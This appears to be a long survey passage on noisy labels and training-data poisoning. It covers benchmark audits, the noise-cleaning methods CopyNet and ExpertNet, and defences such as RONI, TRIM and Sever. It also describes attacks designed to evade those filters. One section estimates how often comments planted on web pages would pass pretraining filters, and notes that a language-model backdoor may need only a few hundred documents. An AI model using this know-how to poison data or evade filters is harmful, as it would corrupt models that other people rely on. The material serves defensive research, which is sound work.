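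Ghiassi and colleagues tested QAL on three datasets of handwritten digits, with 60% and 80% symmetric noise. Each test started with 150 correctly labelled examples and added 900 more in batches. The expert relabelled five examples (10%) in each batch. Averaged over 100 runs, QAL was more accurate than quality filtering alone, expert relabelling alone or no selection. Its accuracy came close to that of a classifier trained on all the correctly labelled examples and no mislabelled ones. At 80% noise, filtering alone was hardly more accurate than training on just the first 150 examples.

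The expert made a large difference partly because correct labels were scarce. At 80% noise, only about 180 of the 900 new examples had correct labels, and the expert supplied roughly 90 more. The simulated expert also never made a mistake, whereas a radiologist shown the most ambiguous scans in an archive probably would.

Later work by some of the same researchers tried to use experts more sparingly. *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data* (2021) describes a version that can limit the number of questions it asks experts per batch, and a lighter one with a single model. DuoLab, the system in *Active Learning for Noisy Data Streams Using Weak and Strong Labelers* (2020), divides a fixed budget between a strong labeller and a weak one.

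### CopyNet and the value of the given label

The third method, CopyNet, tries to learn how experts correct labels. Each training image has a given label, which may be wrong, and a true label from an expert. An image classifier outputs a probability for each class. A second, smaller network takes those probabilities and the given label and learns to predict the true label. Its predictions then serve as training labels for the image classifier.

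At 30% symmetric noise, Ghiassi and colleagues report 88.30% accuracy for CopyNet on CIFAR-10, against 82.45% for the best of four rivals. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 79.92% and 54.18%. But the comparison is unequal, because CopyNet has true labels during training, which the rivals lack, and it receives a given label with each test image, while the rivals receive only the image.

At 30% noise, that label is correct 70% of the time, so a program that ignored the images and copied the given labels would score about 70% on either dataset. On CIFAR-100, it would beat every rival method by more than 15 points.

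*ExpertNet* (Ghiassi, Birke and colleagues, 2020) has the same two-network design as CopyNet and the same scores at 30% noise. The paper also tests the image classifier without the given label, which makes it possible to separate the two advantages.

| Accuracy at 30% noise (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the given label | about 70 | about 70 |
| Best rival, image only | 82.45 | 54.18 |
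| ExpertNet, image only | 81.85 | 56.78 |
| ExpertNet, image and given label | 88.30 | 79.92 |

Without the given label, the lead on CIFAR-10 disappears and the lead on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 25.7 points to 2.6. The remaining lead may come from the true labels, which ExpertNet's training procedure uses for every training image. With a fifth of the training data, ExpertNet still scored 71.72% on CIFAR-100, barely better than copying, while its image classifier alone scored 26.45%.

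The true labels helped the image classifier less than one might expect. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 82.29% at 20% noise to 76.45% at 50%. The researchers did not compare it with an ordinary network trained directly on the true labels, which the noise would not affect.

The gap therefore shows that combining an image classifier with an imperfect label can be more accurate than using either alone, at least when their errors are unrelated. It does not show that CopyNet learns to recognise images better from noisy data. The combination matters for cleaning an archive, where every scan already has a diagnosis. On the CIFAR-100 test images, it reduced the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 20%. A fair test for that job would give the rival methods the same labels to correct. *TrustNet* (2020) uses ExpertNet in a related way, inferring labels for a dataset to estimate its pattern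 of errors.

### Noise that depends on the image

In nearly all these experiments, a computer chose the mislabelled examples at random within each class. People make more mistakes on images that are hard to recognise, and detectors also do badly on those images.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared detectors on both kinds of error. They let each detector flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Each wrong label missed therefore means one correct label flagged, so at a miss rate of 30%, 30% of the flagged labels are correct. CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, Clothing1M contains clothing photographs with labels taken from the surrounding web text, and Food-101N contains food photographs in 101 classes. The last three columns give the percentage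 of wrong labels missed. The confident-learning column is for pruning by class, with predictions from models that had not trained on the example.

| Dataset and errors | Wrong labels | Small loss | Area under the margin | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 50% | 8.5 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 9% | 33.9 | 23.9 | 37.4 |
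| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 38.4 |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 43.8 | 37.7 | 44.7 |

The CIFAR-10 rows give the best comparison of human and random errors, because the images and the network design are the same. All three methods missed far more human errors than random ones. They did worst on the combined labels, which pool the answers of several annotators. Pooling removes isolated mistakes, so the remaining errors are probably on images that confused several people.

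Averaging the margin over training beat the small-loss rule in every row. Pickler and colleagues did slightly better on CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and Food-101N by first averaging the network's probabilities over the epochs and then computing the margin. They also found that testing examples only with models that had not trained on them, the principle behind the Brodley and Friedl filter, usually did not help. Holding examples out leaves less data to train each model, and a network that stops training early enough has not yet memorised many errors.

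In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged did not closely match those that humans recognised.

Training with the small-loss rule can also be worse than doing nothing about the noise when the noise depends on the image. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded CIFAR-10 images with effects such as frost or graininess and had a group of classifiers label the degraded images. They then trained networks on the original images with these labels. For comparison, they used an existing dataset in which imperfect classifiers had labelled the undamaged images. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in per cent.

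| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild frost | 10% | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19% | 78.9 | 84.3 |
| Moderate graininess | 49% | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47% | 59.1 | 42.8 |
| Imperfect classifiers, undamaged images | 48% | 63.3 | 65.8 |

Co-teaching helped when errors were fairly rare, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points in two of the three settings where nearly half the labels were wrong. In the graininess test, the classifiers mislabelled so many other animals and vehicles as frogs that only 24% of the images labelled "frog" showed one. When most similar-looking images share the same wrong label, that label has a smaller loss than the correct one, so co-teaching keeps the errors and discards the correct labels.

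The heavy-noise results may have little bearing on ordinary human mistakes. Islam and colleagues compared their labels with a record of how people disagree about CIFAR-10 images, and the ten closest settings all involved mild noise. Heavy noise is more likely in a dataset labelled by software, where one program can make the same mistake on thousands of similar images.

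## What audits of real datasets and web crawls have found

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers created the wrong labels themselves and knew how many there were. An audit estimates how much of a dataset already in use is wrong. Many audits examine benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models. Unlike a wrong label in training data, a wrong label in a benchmark causes a model's correct answer to be counted as an error.

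### Ten benchmark test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. They used confident learning to find suspect labels, then paid crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to check them. Five workers saw each suspect item next to typical examples of its labelled class and of the class the model predicted, and could choose either class, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose the labelled class alone. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the suspects, and the researchers scaled up the result.

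| Dataset | Suspects checked | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated wrong labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
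| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspect labels as errors, and 3.3% of all labels were wrong. Some of the labels counted as errors reflect disagreement among the workers. Of the 725 film reviews counted as mislabelled, 552 got no majority for any answer.

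The 3.3% is a minimum, because the workers saw only the labels that confident learning had flagged. To estimate what it missed, experts examined 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them unflagged. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five, and rejected the labels of 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures were unflagged, the errors among them add about 14 percentage points to ImageNet's error rate, bringing it to roughly 20%. By the experts' standard, confident learning had flagged only about a quarter of the wrong labels.

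Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking changed a lot when Northcutt and colleagues tested the models only on the pictures with corrected labels. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels of these pictures to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes. The way the pictures were chosen may also explain part of the reversal, because another small network, ResNet-50, had proposed the corrections, which favours models that make similar predictions.

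The researchers then removed correctly labelled pictures at random to imitate a noisier test set. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the share of pictures with corrected labels rose from 2.9% to about 9%. A company with a noisy test set could therefore choose the worse of two models, although ImageNet has too few errors to cause this.

### Checking every label

Some later audits rechecked whole datasets instead of using a detector to choose which labels to check. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to draw a box around every noticeable object in ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

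The difference between 12% and 20% comes largely from how errors were defined. The experts in the 2021 audit counted a label as an error if a second class fitted the picture equally well, whereas Volkov and colleagues counted those pictures separately. Without those pictures, the experts' results would give about 9%. Even careful annotators make mistakes. When the language model GPT-4o disagreed with Volkov's team on difficult pictures, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

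*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and seven student volunteers spent about two years reading them. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. By those definitions, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and roughly half of the mislabelled pages belonged to no category. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31% for letters. Of the "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos.

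Larson and Leach then tried confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, where the reviewers had rejected or doubted 11.8% of the labels. Depending on the classifier used, the method estimated that 2 to 6% of the labels were wrong and flagged between 10.5 and 22.8% of the bad ones. It found the fewest with the most accurate classifier. The original labellers had confused letters with memos so consistently that the classifiers learned to make the same mistake. The best published classifier matches 98.8% of the test labels, so it must reproduce at least 89% of those that the reviewers rejected.

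Audits can also find missing labels. In *KITTI*, a set of street scenes for testing object detectors, annotators for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) marked 60% more objects than the original labels contained, partly because they included objects that the original rules left out.

### One person's photographs in VGG-Face

Training data usually get less scrutiny than test data. VGG-Face, a training set for face recognition, consists of lists of web links to photographs of named people. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that traces a model's mistakes back to its training data. While testing it, the researchers noticed women's faces among VGG-Face's photographs of a male actor, and they checked all 1,000 of his links by hand. Only 49.7% led to a correct photograph, 24.3% led to a plainly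 mislabelled one, and 26.0% no longer worked, so about a third of the photographs they could still open showed somebody else.

The figure covers one identity, which the researchers examined because they had already seen something wrong, so it is weak evidence about VGG-Face as a whole. But it shows that errors can be concentrated in one class. With a third of the photographs wrong, a detector that relies on most labels being correct has a much smaller majority than the dataset's average error rate might suggest. The dead links also mean that two developers who download the "same" dataset in different years will train on different photographs.

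### Language-model benchmarks

A language-model benchmark is usually a list of questions with an answer key, and a wrong entry in the key has the same effect as a wrong label. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They estimate that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, including unclear wording and two right answers, and that the rate in virology is 57%.

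Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank, such as Llama 3.1 405B going from 16th in virology to first when they left out the faulty questions. But the second ranking covered only ten models and 43 questions, and four models tied for first, so it is weak evidence that Llama was the best.

Error rates also vary between benchmarks in the same language. An audit described in *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic test questions, ranging from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in another. Translated tests are especially at risk of errors because translation can change which answer is correct.

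Errors matter more as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the percentage of flawed questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was higher than the leading models' reported error rates. Researchers often respond to high scores by building a harder test from examples that current models fail, but this collects mislabelled examples along with hard ones, because models can fail on either. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's test pictures and kept the 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. About 61% of these had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all the test pictures.

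Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions included only if models failed them, seems to contain wrong answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed 668 of the questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation supplied with the answer. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, though some of that gain could come from reviewers having seen several models' answers during checking. A smaller check in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had an incorrect or physically impossible answer in the key.

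Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key, so a bad test can reject a working program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 found hard, this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 or so flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of its 500. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at about 30%. Reviewers using AI agents counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers counted 249.

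The choice of judge can matter even more when the questions have no definite answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the better one. It flagged 450 pairs, and three language models then judged whether the human choice was wrong. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

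### Would web filters remove planted text?

Developers train language models on far more text than people could check, so they use automatic filters to remove bad pages. These filters check for signs of low quality, such as repetition or too many symbols, not for poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in the public comments under web pages would get past the filters.

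The insertions were simulated. Graf and colleagues worked on saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with short invented questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus, and measured three rates:

- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages carried comments;
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page;
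- about 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed all the filters. General rules kept 28.8% of them, language checks kept 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.

The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would end up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half of the 0.13% figure. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering and the 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards. Filtering also discards many harmless pages, so text planted on every page with comments could make up well over 0.13% of the finished corpus. A real attacker is unlikely to reach that many pages, but a small share of them could be enough, since a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

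The filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and only slightly more, 7.2%, of pages with their original comments. They removed most of the planted text because they remove most pages with comments, whether or not the comments are suspicious. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In a further test, this rewriting removed the signal from nonsense strings and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

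The estimate could be too high, because some websites may block automated comments in ways that are not visible in a saved page. It also comes from a single set of filters, and AI companies that keep their methods private may filter more or less strictly.

### Poison that nobody has noticed

People noticed the attack on Tay quickly because the chatbot posted its offensive messages in public. A backdoor gives no such sign until somebody uses the trigger, so the known attacks may not be typical of all those that have happened.

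Audits can measure how common label errors are, once the auditors have decided what counts as an error, and simulations can test whether ordinary filters remove a known kind of planted text. Neither can measure how much poison a dataset already contains. If 250 documents in a collection of 1,000,000 are poisoned, as in the earlier example, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has a 78% chance of seeing none of them, and would have to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor would also have to recognise it as poisoned, which could be difficult if it is an ordinary-looking comment recommending one brand of car over another.

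## Experiments on sanitising training data against an attacker

Nobody knows how much poisoned data real datasets contain, so researchers test defences by adding it themselves. These experiments differ from those on label noise because someone chooses the bad examples and wants the defender to keep them. A hurried annotator mislabels examples by accident, but an attacker can pick the few that would do the most damage, make them resemble genuine data and make them agree with one another.

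A filter that removes 90% of random label errors probably prevents about 90% of the harm, but if an attacker planted the errors, the 10% it misses could do most of the harm. Researchers therefore usually report the final model's error as well as, or instead of, the share of bad examples caught. They also usually let the attacker add only a small share of the data, assuming the attacker controls just a few accounts or devices.

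### Voting by time slice

Some network-security systems learn what normal traffic to a server looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. They need no labels, but if the training traffic contains an attack, the system learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, clean the traffic first:

1. Cut the training traffic into slices of a few hours and train a small model on each slice.
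2. Let every model i judge every packet, the unit in which data travel over a network. The vote L_i is 1 if the model finds the packet abnormal and 0 if not.
3. Compute the packet's score, (w_1 L_1 + … + w_N L_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N). The weights w are either all equal or the number of packets each model trained on.
4. Discard packets that score above a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

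This resembles the Brodley and Friedl filter, except that the data are split by time. A random split would scatter a two-hour attack over all the parts, whereas with time slices the attack affects only one or two models, and the others can vote against it. If V is 0.35 and the weights are equal, the method can remove an attack that has corrupted almost 65% of the models, as long as all the others flag it. The method needs no trusted data, but it needs a long recording, and every model has to check every packet.

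The researchers tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. Without cleaning of the training data, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets in the test traffic, because it had learned to treat similar packets as normal. After cleaning, it caught all of them, and its false-positive rate on the busiest server rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%. A second detector, Payl, caught between 0 and 64% of the attack packets before cleaning, depending on the server, and between 61 and 87% after. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best detection, so a defender who has to set it in advance might do worse.

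The busiest server's test traffic had 99 attack packets out of roughly 775,000, so only about 11% of Anagram's alarms would be real. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending suspicious packets to a closely monitored copy of the server, which can check them automatically.

The method assumes that attacks are short. When the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29 and 38%, because all the models had learned the packet as normal. They propose that sites share models of the traffic they have discarded, so that an attacker would have to keep up the same attack at all the sites at once.

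### Testing the effect of each example

Another approach measures how much harm an example does. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, with spam that contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, one version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

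Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. It draws 20 emails for training and 50 for testing, trains SpamBayes with and without the candidate email, and counts how many more mistakes the candidate causes. It averages this increase over five random draws and rejects the candidate if the average is large. Because the training sample is small, a single email can have a measurable effect.

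In a small trial, RONI caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each dictionary email caused SpamBayes to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more, so a threshold between these numbers separated the two groups. The trial drew its test emails from the same pool as the training emails, and an attacker might have poisoned that pool. Later researchers used a clean reference set instead.

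RONI failed against attacks aimed at one future email. For example, a company that wants a customer's spam filter to block a competitor's bid might send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use. This spam barely reduces the filter's accuracy on existing email, so RONI has almost nothing to measure. RONI also takes a lot of computation, since it retrains the model at least once for every example. With five draws, checking 10,000 emails takes at least 50,000 training runs, which is practical with 20 emails per run but not with a large neural network.

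### Testing all the data from one source

RONI can also miss poison that is harmful only in quantity. Suppose each poisoned example lowers a model's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and the defender has 100 trusted examples for measuring accuracy. Each mistake on those examples changes the measured accuracy by one point, so removing one poisoned example usually won't change the measured accuracy at all. If the effects add up, removing 100 poisoned examples together will raise accuracy by about two points, which the defender is much more likely to notice.

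*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that tests all the data from one source together. A source could be a sensor, a user account or all the devices with the same software version. The method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source. If the second model is more accurate on a set of trusted examples, the method discards everything from the source. This takes about one retraining per source, so checking 1,000 readings from ten sensors takes about ten retrainings instead of the 1,000 needed to test each reading separately.

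The defender must have a record that the attacker cannot forge, showing where each example came from. Baracaldo and colleagues list trusted computing hardware among the technologies that can protect such records.

They also describe a version for defenders who have no trusted examples. It trains on half of each source's data and evaluates on the other half, and it tests a source by leaving it out of both halves. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because correct answers counted as mistakes on the poisoned evaluation data. Removing the source from both halves raised it to 93%.

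The main experiments used the version with trusted examples. The table gives the final model's percentage accuracy on an artificial two-class dataset, where guessing would score 50%. The RONI column is for an improved version of RONI.

| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No filter | RONI | Source filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
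| 10 | 20% | 50.1 | 50.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 40% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 92.9 |

When the attack reduced the unfiltered model to guessing, RONI hardly helped, while the source filter recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. But with 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, the source filter did worse than no filter. Wrongly discarding an honest device removes 50 good examples, and Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes can be very harmful. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the filter removed nearly all of the poison's effect once it had 150 trusted examples.

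The simulated devices were either completely honest or completely compromised, which suits the method. A compromised account that also sent a lot of good data would be harder to catch, because discarding its data would also do the model some harm. Grouping would also help less if an attacker could open many accounts and send only a few examples from each.

### Measuring distance from the class centre

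Sphere and slab filters don't retrain the model at all. They compare each example with the centre of its class, which is the average of the examples with that label. Let x be the list of measurements for an example, y its label, μ_y the centre of its own class and μ_−y the centre of the other class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the filters as follows:

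- the sphere filter keeps an example if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y;
- the slab filter keeps an example if |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

The sphere filter uses the straight-line distance from the centre. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres. The defender chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y, for example so that each filter removes a fixed share of the data.

Suppose a spam filter counts only the words "prize" and "Tuesday". The average spam email contains "prize" four times and "Tuesday" once, so the spam centre is (4, 1). The centre for legitimate email is (0, 1). For spam, let the sphere radius r be 4 and the slab threshold s be 10. An email labelled "spam" with counts of (4, 6) is 5 away from the spam centre, so the sphere filter removes it. Its slab score, |(0, 5) · (4, 0)|, is 0 because "Tuesday" is equally common in both classes, so the slab filter keeps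 it. An email labelled "spam" with counts of (1, 1) is only 3 away from the spam centre, so the sphere filter keeps it. Its slab score, |(−3, 0) · (4, 0)|, is 12, so the slab filter removes it.

These filters take little compute, but an attacker can shift the centres. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal defender who knew the true centres. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. They also proved approximate upper limits on the damage. When the defender instead computed the centres from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the defence still protected the digits well.

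On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the defender knew the true centres. Each review is a list of almost 90,000 word counts, and most of the words have little to do with whether the review is positive. This gives an attacker many ways to change an example without moving it far from its centre.

### Refitting on the points with the smallest errors

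TRIM is a filter for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a drug dose, from a weighted sum of measurements. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it for a training set of n genuine and p poisoned examples:

1. Pick n of the n + p examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on all n + p examples.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
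4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's loss stops changing.

In the simplest example, the model predicts the average dose for every patient. The genuine doses are 9, 10, 10 and 11, and an attacker has added 30 and 31. If TRIM starts with 9, 10, 11 and 30, their average is 15. The four doses closest to 15 are 9, 10, 10 and 11, so TRIM keeps those and the average becomes 10. The next round selects the same four doses, so TRIM stops.

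TRIM is a version of the small-loss rule, and like co-teaching it needs an estimate of how much of the data is bad. If the defender assumed only one dose was poisoned, TRIM would keep five doses, including the 30, and predict 14. If the defender assumed three were poisoned, TRIM would discard a genuine dose. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with different estimates on real datasets. Low estimates left poison in, high ones discarded useful data, and both increased the model's error.

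Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, with up to 20% of the training data poisoned. They gave TRIM the correct number of poisoned points. In one undefended warfarin model, the poison changed the predicted dose by a median of 139%. With TRIM, errors were at most 1% higher than those of models trained on clean data, and sometimes lower.

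The other defences were much less reliable. On the house prices, the attack multiplied one undefended model's error by 60. Huber regression, an older statistical method that limits the influence of extreme values, made the error under attack more than three times as large as it was with no defence, and RONI made it 18% larger. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house prices, while RONI took almost 16.

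TRIM may keep some poisoned examples if the model fits them well. Jagielski and colleagues argue that such examples have little influence on the model because they must be close to the genuine data, but later attacks cast doubt on this argument.

### Poison chosen with the filters in mind

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the sphere and slab filters and three others:

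- the loss filter removes examples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data;
- the nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour;
- the singular-value filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and removes examples that these directions describe poorly.

The defender used one filter at a time and removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. An attack counted as successful only if it greatly increased the error whichever of the five filters the defender used.

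Older attacks failed this test because their designers had mostly not planned for filters, so the poison stood out. When Koh and colleagues chose the poison with the filters in mind, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset of spam and legitimate emails, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so the attacker added about 124 and the defender removed about 213, but enough poison remained to do serious damage.

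The main reason is that these filters look for examples that differ from the rest. This works for accidental errors, which rarely resemble each other, but an attacker can plant similar poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. A model trained on several similar examples is also more likely to fit them, which gives them a low loss. This undermines TRIM's assumption that examples the model fits well do little harm, since poison may fit well because it has already changed the model.

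The class centres used by the sphere and slab filters are harder to move with only 3% poison. But these filters allow any example within a certain distance of the centre, and when each example has thousands of measurements, an attacker can fit a lot of harmful poison within that distance.

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They used mainly linear classifiers and concentrated on Enron and IMDB, which they expected to be more vulnerable than the image datasets. When the defender trained the model differently from how the attacker expected, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other four still failed. A person might also have noticed the poison, because the attack produced lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable email.

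Even so, the results show that a filter's success against older attacks is poor evidence that it will stop an adaptive attacker.

### Filtering by gradients

One way to catch coordinated poison is to look for its combined effect on the model. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) use each example's gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the example's loss would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. To have a large effect on the model, poisoned examples need large gradients that point in a similar direction. The method works as follows:

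1. Train the model on all the data and compute the gradient g_i of each example.
2. Subtract the average gradient ḡ from each one, and find the direction v in which the results vary most.
3. Give each example the score ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
4. If the scores are large overall, remove some of the highest-scoring examples and start again.

Suppose a model has two parameters and five training examples, with gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (0, −3) and (0, 4). The gradients average to zero because training has converged. They vary most in the second number, so Sever scores each example by the square of that number, which gives 0, 0, 1, 9 and 16. The poisoned example, with gradient (0, 4), has the highest score. But a genuine example scores 9 because the poison has made the model fit it badly, so Sever might remove that one too.

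Sever doesn't need a clean reference set, and it works with many kinds of model. In each round, it has to retrain the model, compute a gradient for every example and find the main direction in which the gradients vary. The defender also has to decide how much variation is normal. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the method limits the effect of poison if the gradients of the clean data are not too spread out.

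The experiments with Sever included the new attacks by Koh and colleagues. On the Enron emails with 1% poison, the error was 7.4% with Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% with other filters. The error without poison was 3%, so the attack more than doubled it even when Sever was used. On a drug-design dataset with 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other filters. It was 1.23 on clean data.

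### Recent tests on regression and malware data

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested attacks designed to avoid detection as well as do damage. They note that most earlier attacks on regression aimed only to do as much damage as possible, which tends to make the poison conspicuous. TRIM, Sever and Huber regression gave poor protection against the new attacks, and some defences made the model worse than having no defence. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence was in use, so the poison did not have to be tailored to a particular filter.

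Poison that looks more normal does less damage per example, so the attacker needs more of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically supply enough through industrial sensors. A few suppliers make most of these sensors, so someone who finds a weakness in one device can often take over many others with little extra effort. The source filter would also have trouble if many sensors were taken over, because it assumes that most sources are honest.

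The researchers propose a new filter, BayesClean, which uses a regression model that estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It rejects examples according to where they fall within that uncertainty, so the defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. It did better than earlier defences when the poison was stealthy and plentiful. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, so these results are weak evidence of how BayesClean would perform against someone who had studied it.

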